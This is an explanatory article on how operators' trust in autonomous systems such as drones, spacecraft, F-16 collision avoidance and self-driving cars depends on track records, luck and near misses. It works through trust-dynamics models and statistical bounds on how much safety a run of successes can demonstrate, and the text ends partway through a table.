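# How Past Success, Luck and Track Record Shape Operators' Trust in Autonomous Systems

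## What trust in a machine is, and what its record contains

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each step. Examples include planetary rovers, inspection drones, missile batteries, self-driving cars and software agents. Operators decide how far to trust these systems largely by looking at how earlier missions ended. This is usually sensible, since a system that keeps failing is likely to fail again. But a mission can also end well for reasons that have little to do with the system, and operators who judge by the outcome then trust it more than they should.

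An operator is a person who assigns tasks to an autonomous system, supervises it or decides whether to use it again. Both the pilot at the console and the manager who approves next month's flights are operators. A system's track record consists of the known outcomes of its past missions and any written accounts of how they came about.

A hypothetical power company owns a drone that inspects pylons. The drone has flown 50 missions, finishing the inspection and returning every time, so the company's log shows 50 successes and no failures. The company now wants to send the drone over a busy road with nobody watching, and the log is its main evidence for deciding whether to do so.

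### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on people and automation takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is exposed to harm. If a company could replace a drone for free and flew it only over empty fields, it would have little to lose, and trust would hardly affect its decision to fly it.

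Reliance is how the operator acts on the attitude of trust, such as by handing over a task or skipping a check on the result. Many researchers conflate the two. The most cited definition at the time of the review, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See instead describe separate steps, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separate these because people's use of a machine doesn't always match their trust in it. An operator may trust the drone completely and still fly it by hand because programming the route takes longer than the flight. A colleague with little faith in it may let it fly itself because she has three other jobs to do. People who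 trust their own skill more than the machine's also tend to keep control. How often people switch a system on is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

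Trust can also be too coarse. If the drone flies superbly in still air and badly in gusts, an operator with one middling level of trust in it will trust it too little on calm days and too much on windy ones. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust follows the separate parts of a system and its changes from moment to moment. A total such as "50 out of 50" makes trust less specific by encouraging a single judgment of the whole machine in all weather.

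*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust more narrowly, as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do the tasks set for it. This definition is workable for a missile battery, but it leaves less room for why the system does what it does. The brief also quotes a warning from a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses that trust is "not an innate trait of the system". Engineers can improve a drone, but the calibration of trust also depends on how its operators see it.

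### Performance, process and purpose

Operators never observe a system's ability directly, so they rely on other information. Lee and See sort this information into three categories, building on a distinction that John Lee and Neville Moray drew in 1992.

Performance is what the system does, including its "current and historical operation", and covers how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. For the drone, performance is the 50 finished inspections, and process is the way it estimates its distance from a cable. Its purpose is to inspect pylons in daylight, which gives the operator no reason to trust it to fly over traffic at night.

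A track record is direct evidence only of performance. Operators have to infer process and purpose. According to Lee and See, people watch what a system does, form a view of its inner mechanism, and infer from that what the designer meant it to do. They also reason in the opposite direction, from the designer's aims to the likely mechanism and then to the likely results. This is reasonable, and it is how anyone learns about a device they cannot open. But very different mechanisms can produce the same run of good results, so the inference from performance to process is weaker than it feels.

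Some laboratory evidence suggests that people distinguish the three grounds. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it on three scales, one for each ground. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. Whether a fault was present had its largest effect on the process ratings. Participants thus treated a fault, more than good or bad output, as evidence about the plant's inner workings. That is a reason to record faults even when the mission succeeds, because a log of outcomes alone omits that evidence.

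Operators can trust a machine before they have any experience of it. In another experiment that Lee and See review, by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of trust based on its purpose. Lee and See also argue, mostly from studies of trust between people, that trust with only one basis is more volatile than trust with several. If that also holds for machines, trust based only on a run of successes should be fairly fragile. Lee and See are careful about the comparison, since a machine has a purpose given by its designers but no loyalty or goodwill.

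Performance records are also limited by how they grow. An operator can safely check a system that highlights possible targets by watching it without acting on its advice. But with a system that acts, such as an automatic pump controller, the operator has nothing to watch until someone lets it run. The drone is such a system, so the company could build up its record only by taking the risk that the record is supposed to help it judge.

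The other limit is that the machine may have changed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) makes this point about AI chatbots that remember their users. Such a chatbot adapts, so by the five-hundredth exchange a person is dealing with a meaningfully different system from the one at the tenth, and the company may also alter the model without telling anyone. Part of a software agent's record may therefore describe an earlier version. The invented drone does not have this problem, because it has run the same software throughout and mechanics have restored it to its earlier condition after any damage.

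### What a log may enter as a success

The drone's log has one column for the result, and every entry in it is "success". The flight data would show differences between the flights logged that way.

Thirty-eight of the 50 missions were clean successes, meaning the drone completed the inspection without causing harm, coming close to a serious loss or needing help.

Eight missions were costly successes, meaning they reached their goal but caused damage, injury or loss. The drone and its photographs came back each time, but something on the aircraft or at the site was broken.

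Four flights were near misses, in which nothing broke but the company could easily have lost the drone, and only chance prevented it. On one of them, a gust carried the drone toward a live cable and died down just before contact. The idea of a near miss comes from research on how organisations learn. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) adds that the expectation of disaster must be more than trivial, so the term doesn't cover every flight on which something might conceivably have gone wrong. Treating these four flights as proof of good flying would be outcome bias, the habit of judging a performance by its result when its quality can be judged directly.

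A log can also hide the fact that a mission succeeded only because a person took over after the machine failed. The drone example leaves out such missions to keep the numbers simple.

Boeing's Starliner, a largely automated capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, shows how hard it can be to put a real mission in a single category. NASA launched it with two astronauts on June 5, 2024. As it approached the station, propulsion failures left it unable to manoeuvre, but flight controllers and crew regained control and it docked. NASA later judged it unfit to bring the astronauts home, and it landed empty that September. By the crudest standard the mission was a success, since the crew reached the station, nobody was hurt and the capsule came back in one piece, but it was also a very costly rescue.

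NASA took well over a year to classify the flight as a mishap. In February 2026 it placed the flight in its most serious category, Type A. The cost was about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold for that category, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The article also reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, counted the failure to declare a mishap at the start among the agency's own mistakes. Isaacman also said that NASA had let its wish for two competing crew carriers influence engineering and operational decisions. The facts of the flight were the same in 2024 and 2026, but an operator who looked up its classification would have formed a different impression in each year.

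Official categories do not remove the difficulty, because agencies define them differently. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) compares their definitions. Under the NASA rule it reproduces, unplanned damage to property makes an event a mishap even if the mission succeeds. A close call costs less than $20,000 and causes no injury that needs more than first aid, but could have been a mishap in the worst case. NASA called the problems on Starliner's first uncrewed test, in 2019, a "high visibility close call". The Air Force and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, do not use the term "close call". By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration's newer rules for commercial spaceflight count some events as mishaps because they carried a high risk of serious injury, even if nobody was hurt.

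The Pentagon puts the destruction of an aircraft in its top class of mishap, but exempts the smaller groups of drones from that criterion. Losing one of these drones reaches the top class only if the damage comes to $2.5 million or more, or if someone dies or is permanently disabled. A fleet of cheap drones could therefore crash regularly without a single top-class mishap on its record. The rules also change over time. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) reported that the version behind the NASA definitions above was due to expire that July, with a replacement nearly finished. Anyone comparing two track records should check what each one includes before comparing the totals.

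### Luck

NASA's test for a close call covers how bad the outcome could have been but not what prevented that outcome, which matters more when judging a machine.

Luck is the part of an outcome that the system's quality did not determine. We can picture the same drone flying the same mission many times, with small changes in things it can't control, such as the timing of a gust, the position of a parked crane or the angle of the sun. The drone's safe return from the real mission owed little to luck if it would return from nearly all of these imagined flights, and a good deal if it would crash on a third of them.

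How a near miss should count in a machine's record depends on what prevented the accident. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health professionals, draws on research by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin to distinguish "resilient" near misses, where good work prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where luck did. The article treats these mainly as two ways of seeing an event. That seems right as psychology, but there is usually also a fact about which of the two happened. If the drone stopped a metre from the cable because its collision sensor worked as designed, the flight counts in the drone's favour and belongs with the clean ones, but if it stopped there because the wind dropped, the flight belongs with the four near misses. The log entry is the same in both cases, so operators can tell them apart only by checking the flight data.

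A clean mission can also be the result of luck. Some of the 38 may have been clean because the weather was mild and the drone never met anything difficult. Bad luck matters too, since a very good machine can be lost to a freak event that almost no design would have survived.

Whether a rescue by humans counts as luck depends on what is being judged. The skill of Starliner's crew and controllers counts as luck if we judge only the capsule, because it isn't part of the capsule's quality, but it is part of what the mission tested if we judge the capsule and its crew together. This distinction matters most when an operator plans to take the people away, because a record earned under supervision reflects both the machine and its supervisors. The power company's 50 flights are such a record if anyone was standing by, even if they never touched the controls.

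### Three claims that people rest on a record

People use a machine's track record to support at least three claims: that the machine has survived, that it is safe, and that it behaves as intended. In conversation, they easily move from one claim to another.

The drone went out 50 times and came back every time. This is a statement about the past, and the log is enough to establish it.

To say that the drone is safe is to say that future missions are unlikely to harm people, property or the aircraft itself. To infer this from the log, the company needs to know how much a run of 50 missions can show about the chance of failure, and whether future missions will resemble past ones. A busy road, for example, is a very different setting from a field. The company also has to decide what counts as harm. If broken equipment counts, the eight costly missions are evidence against safety, even though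 they appear in the log as evidence for it.

The claim that the drone behaves as intended is about process and purpose. It means that the drone does what its designers and operators want, for the reason they want, including in situations it has not yet encountered. Suppose the designers wanted a drone that avoids cables by detecting them. A drone that only follows stored routes, which happen to avoid every cable on the company's map, would produce the same log until someone strung a new cable.

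## How confidence changes from one mission to the next

Everyone at the power company had formed an opinion of the drone before its fiftieth flight. The people who fly it adjusted their trust each time they watched it come back. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most experiments on trust in automation miss this process because they give participants a questionnaire only at the end. A smaller group of studies asks people to rate their trust in a machine repeatedly while they work with it.

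### Trust ratings trial by trial

The classic study of this kind is Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

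Lee and Moray then used time-series analysis, a set of methods for data in which each value depends partly on the ones before it. Their model predicts trust on a given trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. A simplified version looks like this:

trust now = a × (trust before) + b × (output) − c × (fault)

Here "fault" is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not, and *a* is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.8 and a fault takes two points off the rating. If the plant then runs normally, trust is still 1.6 points lower than it would have been on the next trial, 1.28 points lower on the one after that, and less than a tenth of a point lower after 14 trials. A fault therefore goes on lowering trust for some time after the plant has recovered, but the effect shrinks by the same proportion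 each trial.

Manzey and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2012 with a different simulator. Their participants saw the automation succeed 20 times and fail once or twice, and rated their trust five times along the way. Trust fell sharply after the failures. The researchers described two feedback loops, one in which successes build trust and one in which failures reduce it. Five ratings are too few to show how trust changed between them, so the pasteurisation study gives more detail.

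### Small steps, heavy failures and settling down

Yang and colleagues list three regularities in how trust changes over time, which they call continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

Continuity means that operators' trust after a mission stays close to what it was before. The drone's operators carry their trust over from earlier flights, and one more good flight raises it only slightly.

Negativity bias means that a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. The pasteurisation study and Manzey's experiment both found this, but failures were rare in both. The bias also holds when failures are common. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, the automation failed in up to 30% of trials, and wrong advice lowered trust by about four points out of 100 while correct advice raised it by one or two.

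Stabilization means that an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same machine. By the fortieth flight, an operator has usually decided how much to trust the drone, and she may be checking it less closely than she did at the start.

Operators can lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without overreacting, despite what the word "bias" suggests. Take a machine that works nine times out of ten and an operator whose trust in it has settled. For her trust to stay level on average, each failure has to reduce it by nine times as much as each success adds. She also learns less from a success, which she expected, than from a failure. To show that operators overreact, a researcher would have to compare their trust with the trust that the machine's record justifies.

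### A model that adds up successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built the three regularities into a formula. They represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. In this model α collects good experience and β collects bad. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

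trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds a fixed weight to α after each success and a different fixed weight to β after each failure. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before using the machine. The model estimates these starting values and both weights separately for each person.

Suppose a new operator starts with α = 1 and β = 1, which gives a trust of 0.50. For her, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. The table shows her trust over 84 missions.

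| What has happened | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 21 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 failure after that | 21 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 63 more successes | 84 | 4 | 0.95 |

It takes 63 successes to restore trust to its level before the failure because trust in this model depends only on the ratio of α to β. Before the failure, that ratio was 21 to 1. The failure raised β to 4, so α has to rise from 21 to 84 to restore the ratio. In general, the number of successes needed to cancel one failure is the ratio of α to β just before the failure, multiplied by the ratio of the failure weight to the success weight.

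The same operator's confidence would reach 0.98 after the drone's 50 flights if she counted them all as successes. One crash would then lower it to 0.93, a smaller fall than in the table, but it would take 153 good flights to return to 0.98. With a long record, confidence therefore falls less after a failure but takes longer to recover.

All three regularities follow from the arithmetic. Trust moves in small steps because each mission adds only a little to the totals, and it settles because the same addition matters less as the totals grow. Giving failures a larger weight makes them change trust more than successes do, but even with equal weights, a failure after 20 successes would lower this operator's trust by about 0.04, while another success would raise it by only 0.002. So some of what looks like negativity bias would appear even in an operator who counted successes and failures equally.

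The level at which trust settles depends on how often the machine succeeds. With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, the operator's trust would approach 0.75 for a machine that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.97 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Both levels are below the machine's success rate, so she seems fairly cautious, though the comparison is loose because a trust rating isn't a probability. The heavier weight on failures can't prevent overtrust before the first failure. Until then, β stays at 1 and her trust climbs towards 1, however likely the machine is to fail.

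Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as successes and which as failures. The power company's log counts the drone's four near misses as successes. If the operator treated them as failures instead, α would be 47 and β would be 13, and her trust after 50 flights would be 0.78. The eight costly successes raise the same problem, which the formula doesn't resolve.

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), a paper on human-robot teams, gives the typical error as 0.072, or about seven points on a 100-point scale. That is good for such a simple formula, and Yang and colleagues report that it beat earlier models. But the failure in the table moved trust by only 11 points, so an error of seven could hide much of the effect of a single mission.

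The time-series model and the Beta model also differ on how trust recovers. In the time-series model, the effect of a fault fades at the same rate however long the record is, whereas in the Beta model the failure stays in β permanently and later successes can only dilute it. Results from driving simulators fit the time-series model's quicker recovery somewhat better. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives and found that it rose over the first interactions, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered during the same drive. It is hard to say how many successes that recovery took, because smooth driving has no obvious unit to count.

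### The order and kind of failures

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures affects an operator's trust along the way but not her final trust. One failure and 20 successes give a final trust of 0.84 whether the failure comes first or last. If it comes first, her trust is 0.20 after that mission and stays below 0.50 until the third success.

Order can then matter because it affects whether she keeps using the drone. An operator whose trust is only 0.20 probably has more confidence in her own skill and may well take the drone out of service. The 20 successes would then never happen, and her opinion would never improve. If the first flight had succeeded by luck, she would have kept using the drone. Two identical machines could end up with very different reputations because their first failures came at different times.

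The kind of failure matters as well, which a simple count cannot capture. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot arm. A tangram is a puzzle in which flat pieces fit together to make a shape. The robot placed four of the seven pieces and the participant placed the other three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles the researchers made the robot fail in one of three ways:

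- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- It put a triangle in the space meant for a parallelogram.
- It failed to close its gripper and carried on as though it were holding the piece.

Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw three different failures once each. Trust and ratings of the robot's intelligence fell less among those who saw the same failure repeatedly. For perceived intelligence, the difference was clearest at the second failure. The severity of the previous failure also affected people's reactions to the current one, especially their trust.

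The researchers also varied what the robot did after failing. In one condition it carried on without comment. In another it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix any problem. In the third it explained the fault and corrected anything that needed correcting. Participants rated the robot higher in the two conditions where it acknowledged the failure, particularly after a bad grip or a misplaced piece.

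People probably reacted less strongly to repeated failures because they had learned what to expect. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite related findings from longer use. In one study, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. In another, people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. Trust in these cases seems to have followed people's ability to predict the machine at least as much as its success rate.

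This can be sensible. An operator can plan around a drone that always pauses for 15 seconds before landing, whereas a drone with a new fault every week may have a deeper problem. But familiarity doesn't make a dangerous fault safer. The failures in the tangram experiment couldn't hurt anyone or damage the pieces, so they give little idea of how people would respond to a fault that could.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell more after a robot's first failure than after later ones. The Beta model shows the same pattern, since a second failure straight after the one in the table would lower the score by 9 points instead of 11. It cannot represent another of Nesset's findings, that a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

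### Records learned from other people

Few people who rely on a machine have watched all its missions. The power company's manager may never have seen the drone fly, and a newly hired pilot knows only what her colleagues have told her about it.

*TIP* (2023) extends the Beta formula to teams of several people and several robots. When a colleague trusts a robot more than you do, the model increases your α by the product of a weight, your trust in the colleague, and the gap between the colleague's trust in the robot and your own. When the colleague trusts the robot less than you do, the model increases your β instead.

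Suppose you are new to the robot, with α and β both at 1, and a colleague whose judgment you trust at 0.8 trusts the robot at 0.95. With a weight of 1, your α rises by 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.36, and your trust goes from 0.50 to 0.58. Watching one successful mission yourself would have raised it to 0.67. The formula uses only the strength of your colleague's trust, not the evidence behind it, so if two colleagues watched the same flight and both told you about it, you would count that flight twice.

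Some of the best field evidence on second-hand records comes from American F-16 pilots who fly with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

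Development of the system began in 1983 or earlier, and pilots fiercely resisted it, according to *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators. The US Air Force began using the system in its fleet in September 2014. In February 2015, press reports credited it with saving its first F-16, over Syria, according to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015). Most pilots will never need such a rescue, so they have to learn about the system's rescues from others.

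#### Test pilots

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown the system during its development. They asked the pilots to mark on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Eleven completed the graph. They tended to show far less trust at first than the system's capability warranted, and only slightly less by the time of the study. The pilots rated their initial trust from memory, and the researchers acknowledge that people involved in developing a system may view it too favorably.

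The test pilots said that, even before they flew the system, they trusted it more because they thought highly of the teams who built it. They were also more inclined to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

Operators can also lose trust in a system because of another system's failures. There was gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, but none of the aircraft that had crashed were carrying it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with other systems. Koltai and colleagues attribute the confusion to similar names, heavy use of acronyms, the long development and perhaps rumours from the system's opponents.

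The test pilots' main worry was an unwanted activation, in which the system pulls the aircraft up before the pilot thinks it necessary. To prevent this, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, then rate how anxious they had been. They used the results to set the system to act only when about 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and secondarily because it reliably prevented crashes. This order makes sense because pilots carry the system on every flight but hardly ever need it, while a false alarm could spoil any mission.

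#### Pilots in regular service

A larger study tracked operational pilots' opinions after the system entered service. The table gives the results for F-16 pilots from *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides on work at the US Air Force's research laboratory.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Level of trust | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
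| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high, across the board | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to the uncertainty. Good and bad stories circulated, and some units turned the system off for certain kinds of flying. One early save raised trust considerably. By the second year, stories of saves had spread through the whole community, and Lyons describes the video-recorded rescue of a student pilot as the tipping point. By the third year, that video had become "kind of legendary".

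An earlier presentation, *Trust in Automation Research* (Lyons, 2017), reported only four of these rescues since 2014. Yet trust was very high by the third year, when the system had never activated for about two-thirds of the pilots. Their own experience of activations can't explain that trust.

In the surveys, too, pilots who thought the system performed well tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.63 in the first year and 0.62 in the second. When Lyons considered several possible influences together, the weight of perceived performance rose from 0.39 to 0.53 between the two years, while that of perceived benefits fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Lyons linked this change to the spread of save stories. The performance scale used pilots' agreement with statements such as "Auto-GCAS is reliable" to measure their beliefs about the system's record, and many of those beliefs must have been based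 on what other pilots had told them.

However, the study can't isolate the effect of the stories. Over the same period, pilots learned more about the system, and their training began to cover a related function that let them trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves. Some of the rise in trust probably came from this familiarity rather than from the four saves. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half between the first year and the third.

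Although test pilots had worried about unwanted activations, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported that these activations did not harm the system's reputation in the first year, which the researchers had not expected. Pilots blamed faults on hardware problems, which helped them keep trusting the system. In the second year a new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern, but trust still rose, and by the third year a fix was on its way. Operators seem to forgive a failure more readily when they know its cause and expect somebody to repair it. A model that gives every failure the same fixed weight would not account for this.

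The four saves are better evidence than four safe returns by the power company's drone would be. Most of the drone's flights would have ended well even with a broken collision sensor, but a fighter on course to hit the ground with a disoriented or unconscious pilot is very unlikely to recover by luck, so each save shows that the system worked when it was needed. However, a pilot who hears about the student's rescue from five colleagues still knows of only one rescue. Even a pilot who has watched every video doesn't know how often the system failed to pull up when it should have.

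## How much safety a run of successes can show

In the Beta model, the operator's trust in the drone was 0.98 after 50 successful flights. Whether that is too high depends on how much safety 50 successes can show.

Something broke on eight of the 50 flights, so the company can estimate the drone's damage rate at about 16%. But it has never lost the drone in a crash, and dividing zero crashes by 50 flights gives an implausible crash rate of zero. Estimating a failure rate from a record without failures requires a different method.

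### The rule of three

Suppose the drone has the same chance p of crashing on every flight, and no flight affects another. It then survives one flight with probability 1 − p and n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The table shows the result for 50 flights.

| Chance of a crash on each flight | Chance of 50 flights without a crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
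| 0.1% | 95% |

The company can rule out a crash rate of one flight in ten, because a drone that unreliable would almost certainly have crashed by now. But a rate of one in a hundred is still possible, since a drone with that rate would have a perfect log more often than not.

Statisticians usually summarize this as the failure probability at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. For 50 flights, (1 − p)^50 equals 0.05 when p is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound on the drone's failure probability. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. For the drone, this "rule of three" gives 3/50, or 6%.

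Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that confidence in this classical sense describes how demanding the test was. Here, 95% confidence means that if the drone's failure probability were above 5.8%, it would have had at most a 5% chance of 50 successes in a row. It does not mean we can be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 5.8%. That would also depend on what we believed about the drone beforehand.

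If the crash rate could be as high as one flight in 17, the company has poor grounds for flying over a busy road. To lower that upper bound to one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 flights without a crash, which would take over eight years at one flight a day.

### The chance that the next flights succeed

Operators usually care less about a bound than about whether the next flights will succeed. Forecasting this requires a prior, and the simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first flight.

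The forecast then follows from a thought experiment. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 to be the drone's failure probability, then draw another for each flight, and let a flight fail if its number is lower than the drone's. The drone survives n flights only if its own number is the lowest of all n + 1. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so this has a chance of 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the drone survives n + m flights with a chance of 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of surviving all n + m flights by the chance of surviving the first n gives the chance that the next m succeed:

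chance = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

This is a general form of Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. For the drone's next flight it gives 51/52, or 0.98, the same as the operator's trust in the Beta model. Her trust is reasonable as a forecast for one flight. But the chance that the next 50 flights all succeed is only 51/101, about one half, and for the next 250 it is 17%. She would be overconfident if she felt 98% sure that a whole season would go without a failure. A longer record doesn't remove the problem, because under this prior the chance of repeating any long clean run is about one half.

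The uniform prior is an odd description of what people believe. It implies a 50% chance of a crash on the first flight, and no company would launch a drone at that risk. It also assigns zero probability to the drone never crashing. Still, in a study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that it requires almost the same amount of testing as the classical method, with a constant difference of one mile.

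### Targets too strict to test

For some systems, the acceptable failure probability is so low that no record of practical length could demonstrate it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993). Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini restate it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), with civil aviation as an example. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

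By the rule of three, showing that a system has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A system could therefore be far less safe than the rules require and still pass any test its maker could realistically run. The succession formula leads to the same conclusion. After 10,000 clean hours, an assessor who started with the uniform prior would give the system about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving a billion more.

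Any confidence beyond what the test supports has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the design. Western aviation regulators accept this and ask software developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, rather than to provide statistical evidence about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Statistical testing is more feasible for nuclear plants because they have several layers of protection, so no single system usually needs such extreme reliability.

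But good practices do not guarantee good software. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A fault like that has a 47% chance of never appearing in 50 flights.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used the same reasoning as the rule of three, with a mile in place of a flight. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the confidence C that comes from n failure-free miles is:

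C = 1 − R^n

Solving for n gives the number of miles required:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers covered almost 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The probability of driving a mile without a death, R, was therefore about 0.9999999891. Self-driving cars would have to drive ln(0.05) / ln(R), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

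Claims about more common events take much less driving to support. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million failure-free miles, and for reported crashes it gives about 1.6 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' death rate were as low as human drivers', estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which the cars would kill about 96 people. A lower death rate would take even more miles to estimate that precisely.

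### Adding what people knew beforehand

Before the power company launched its drone, engineers had presumably tested the software, and similar drones may have flown for years. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the drone's record. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and uses the record to update it to a posterior. But few people can defend a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

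Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this difficulty. An assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the method calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Zhao and colleagues applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because that is the kind of unsafe car a clean record is least able to rule out. Her odds that the car is safe are 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, she needs enough clean driving to multiply her odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts 10% confident has to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Both assessors could accept the same driving record and still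 defend a different figure from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Bishop and colleagues use the same approach to forecast how long a system will keep running without a mishap. Their assessor supplies one number, the probability P that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. A system without such faults will never have a mishap, however long it runs.

With probability 1 − P the system does have a fault. Let x be the chance that a system with that fault survives as much operation as the record contains. It then has a chance of x^(1+k) of surviving the past operation and k times as much again. Taking both possibilities together, the chance of surviving the past was P + (1 − P)x, and the chance of surviving past and future is P + (1 − P)x^(1+k). Since the system has in fact survived the past, the chance that it survives the future is:

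(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor tries every value between 0 and 1 and keeps the lowest forecast. Spreading her doubt over several values of x can't produce a lower one, because for a given average of x, it raises the average of x^(1+k), which increases the fraction's numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged.

Take P = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, so k = 5.

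| Chance that a faulty system survived the past (x) | Chance of surviving the future |
|---|---|
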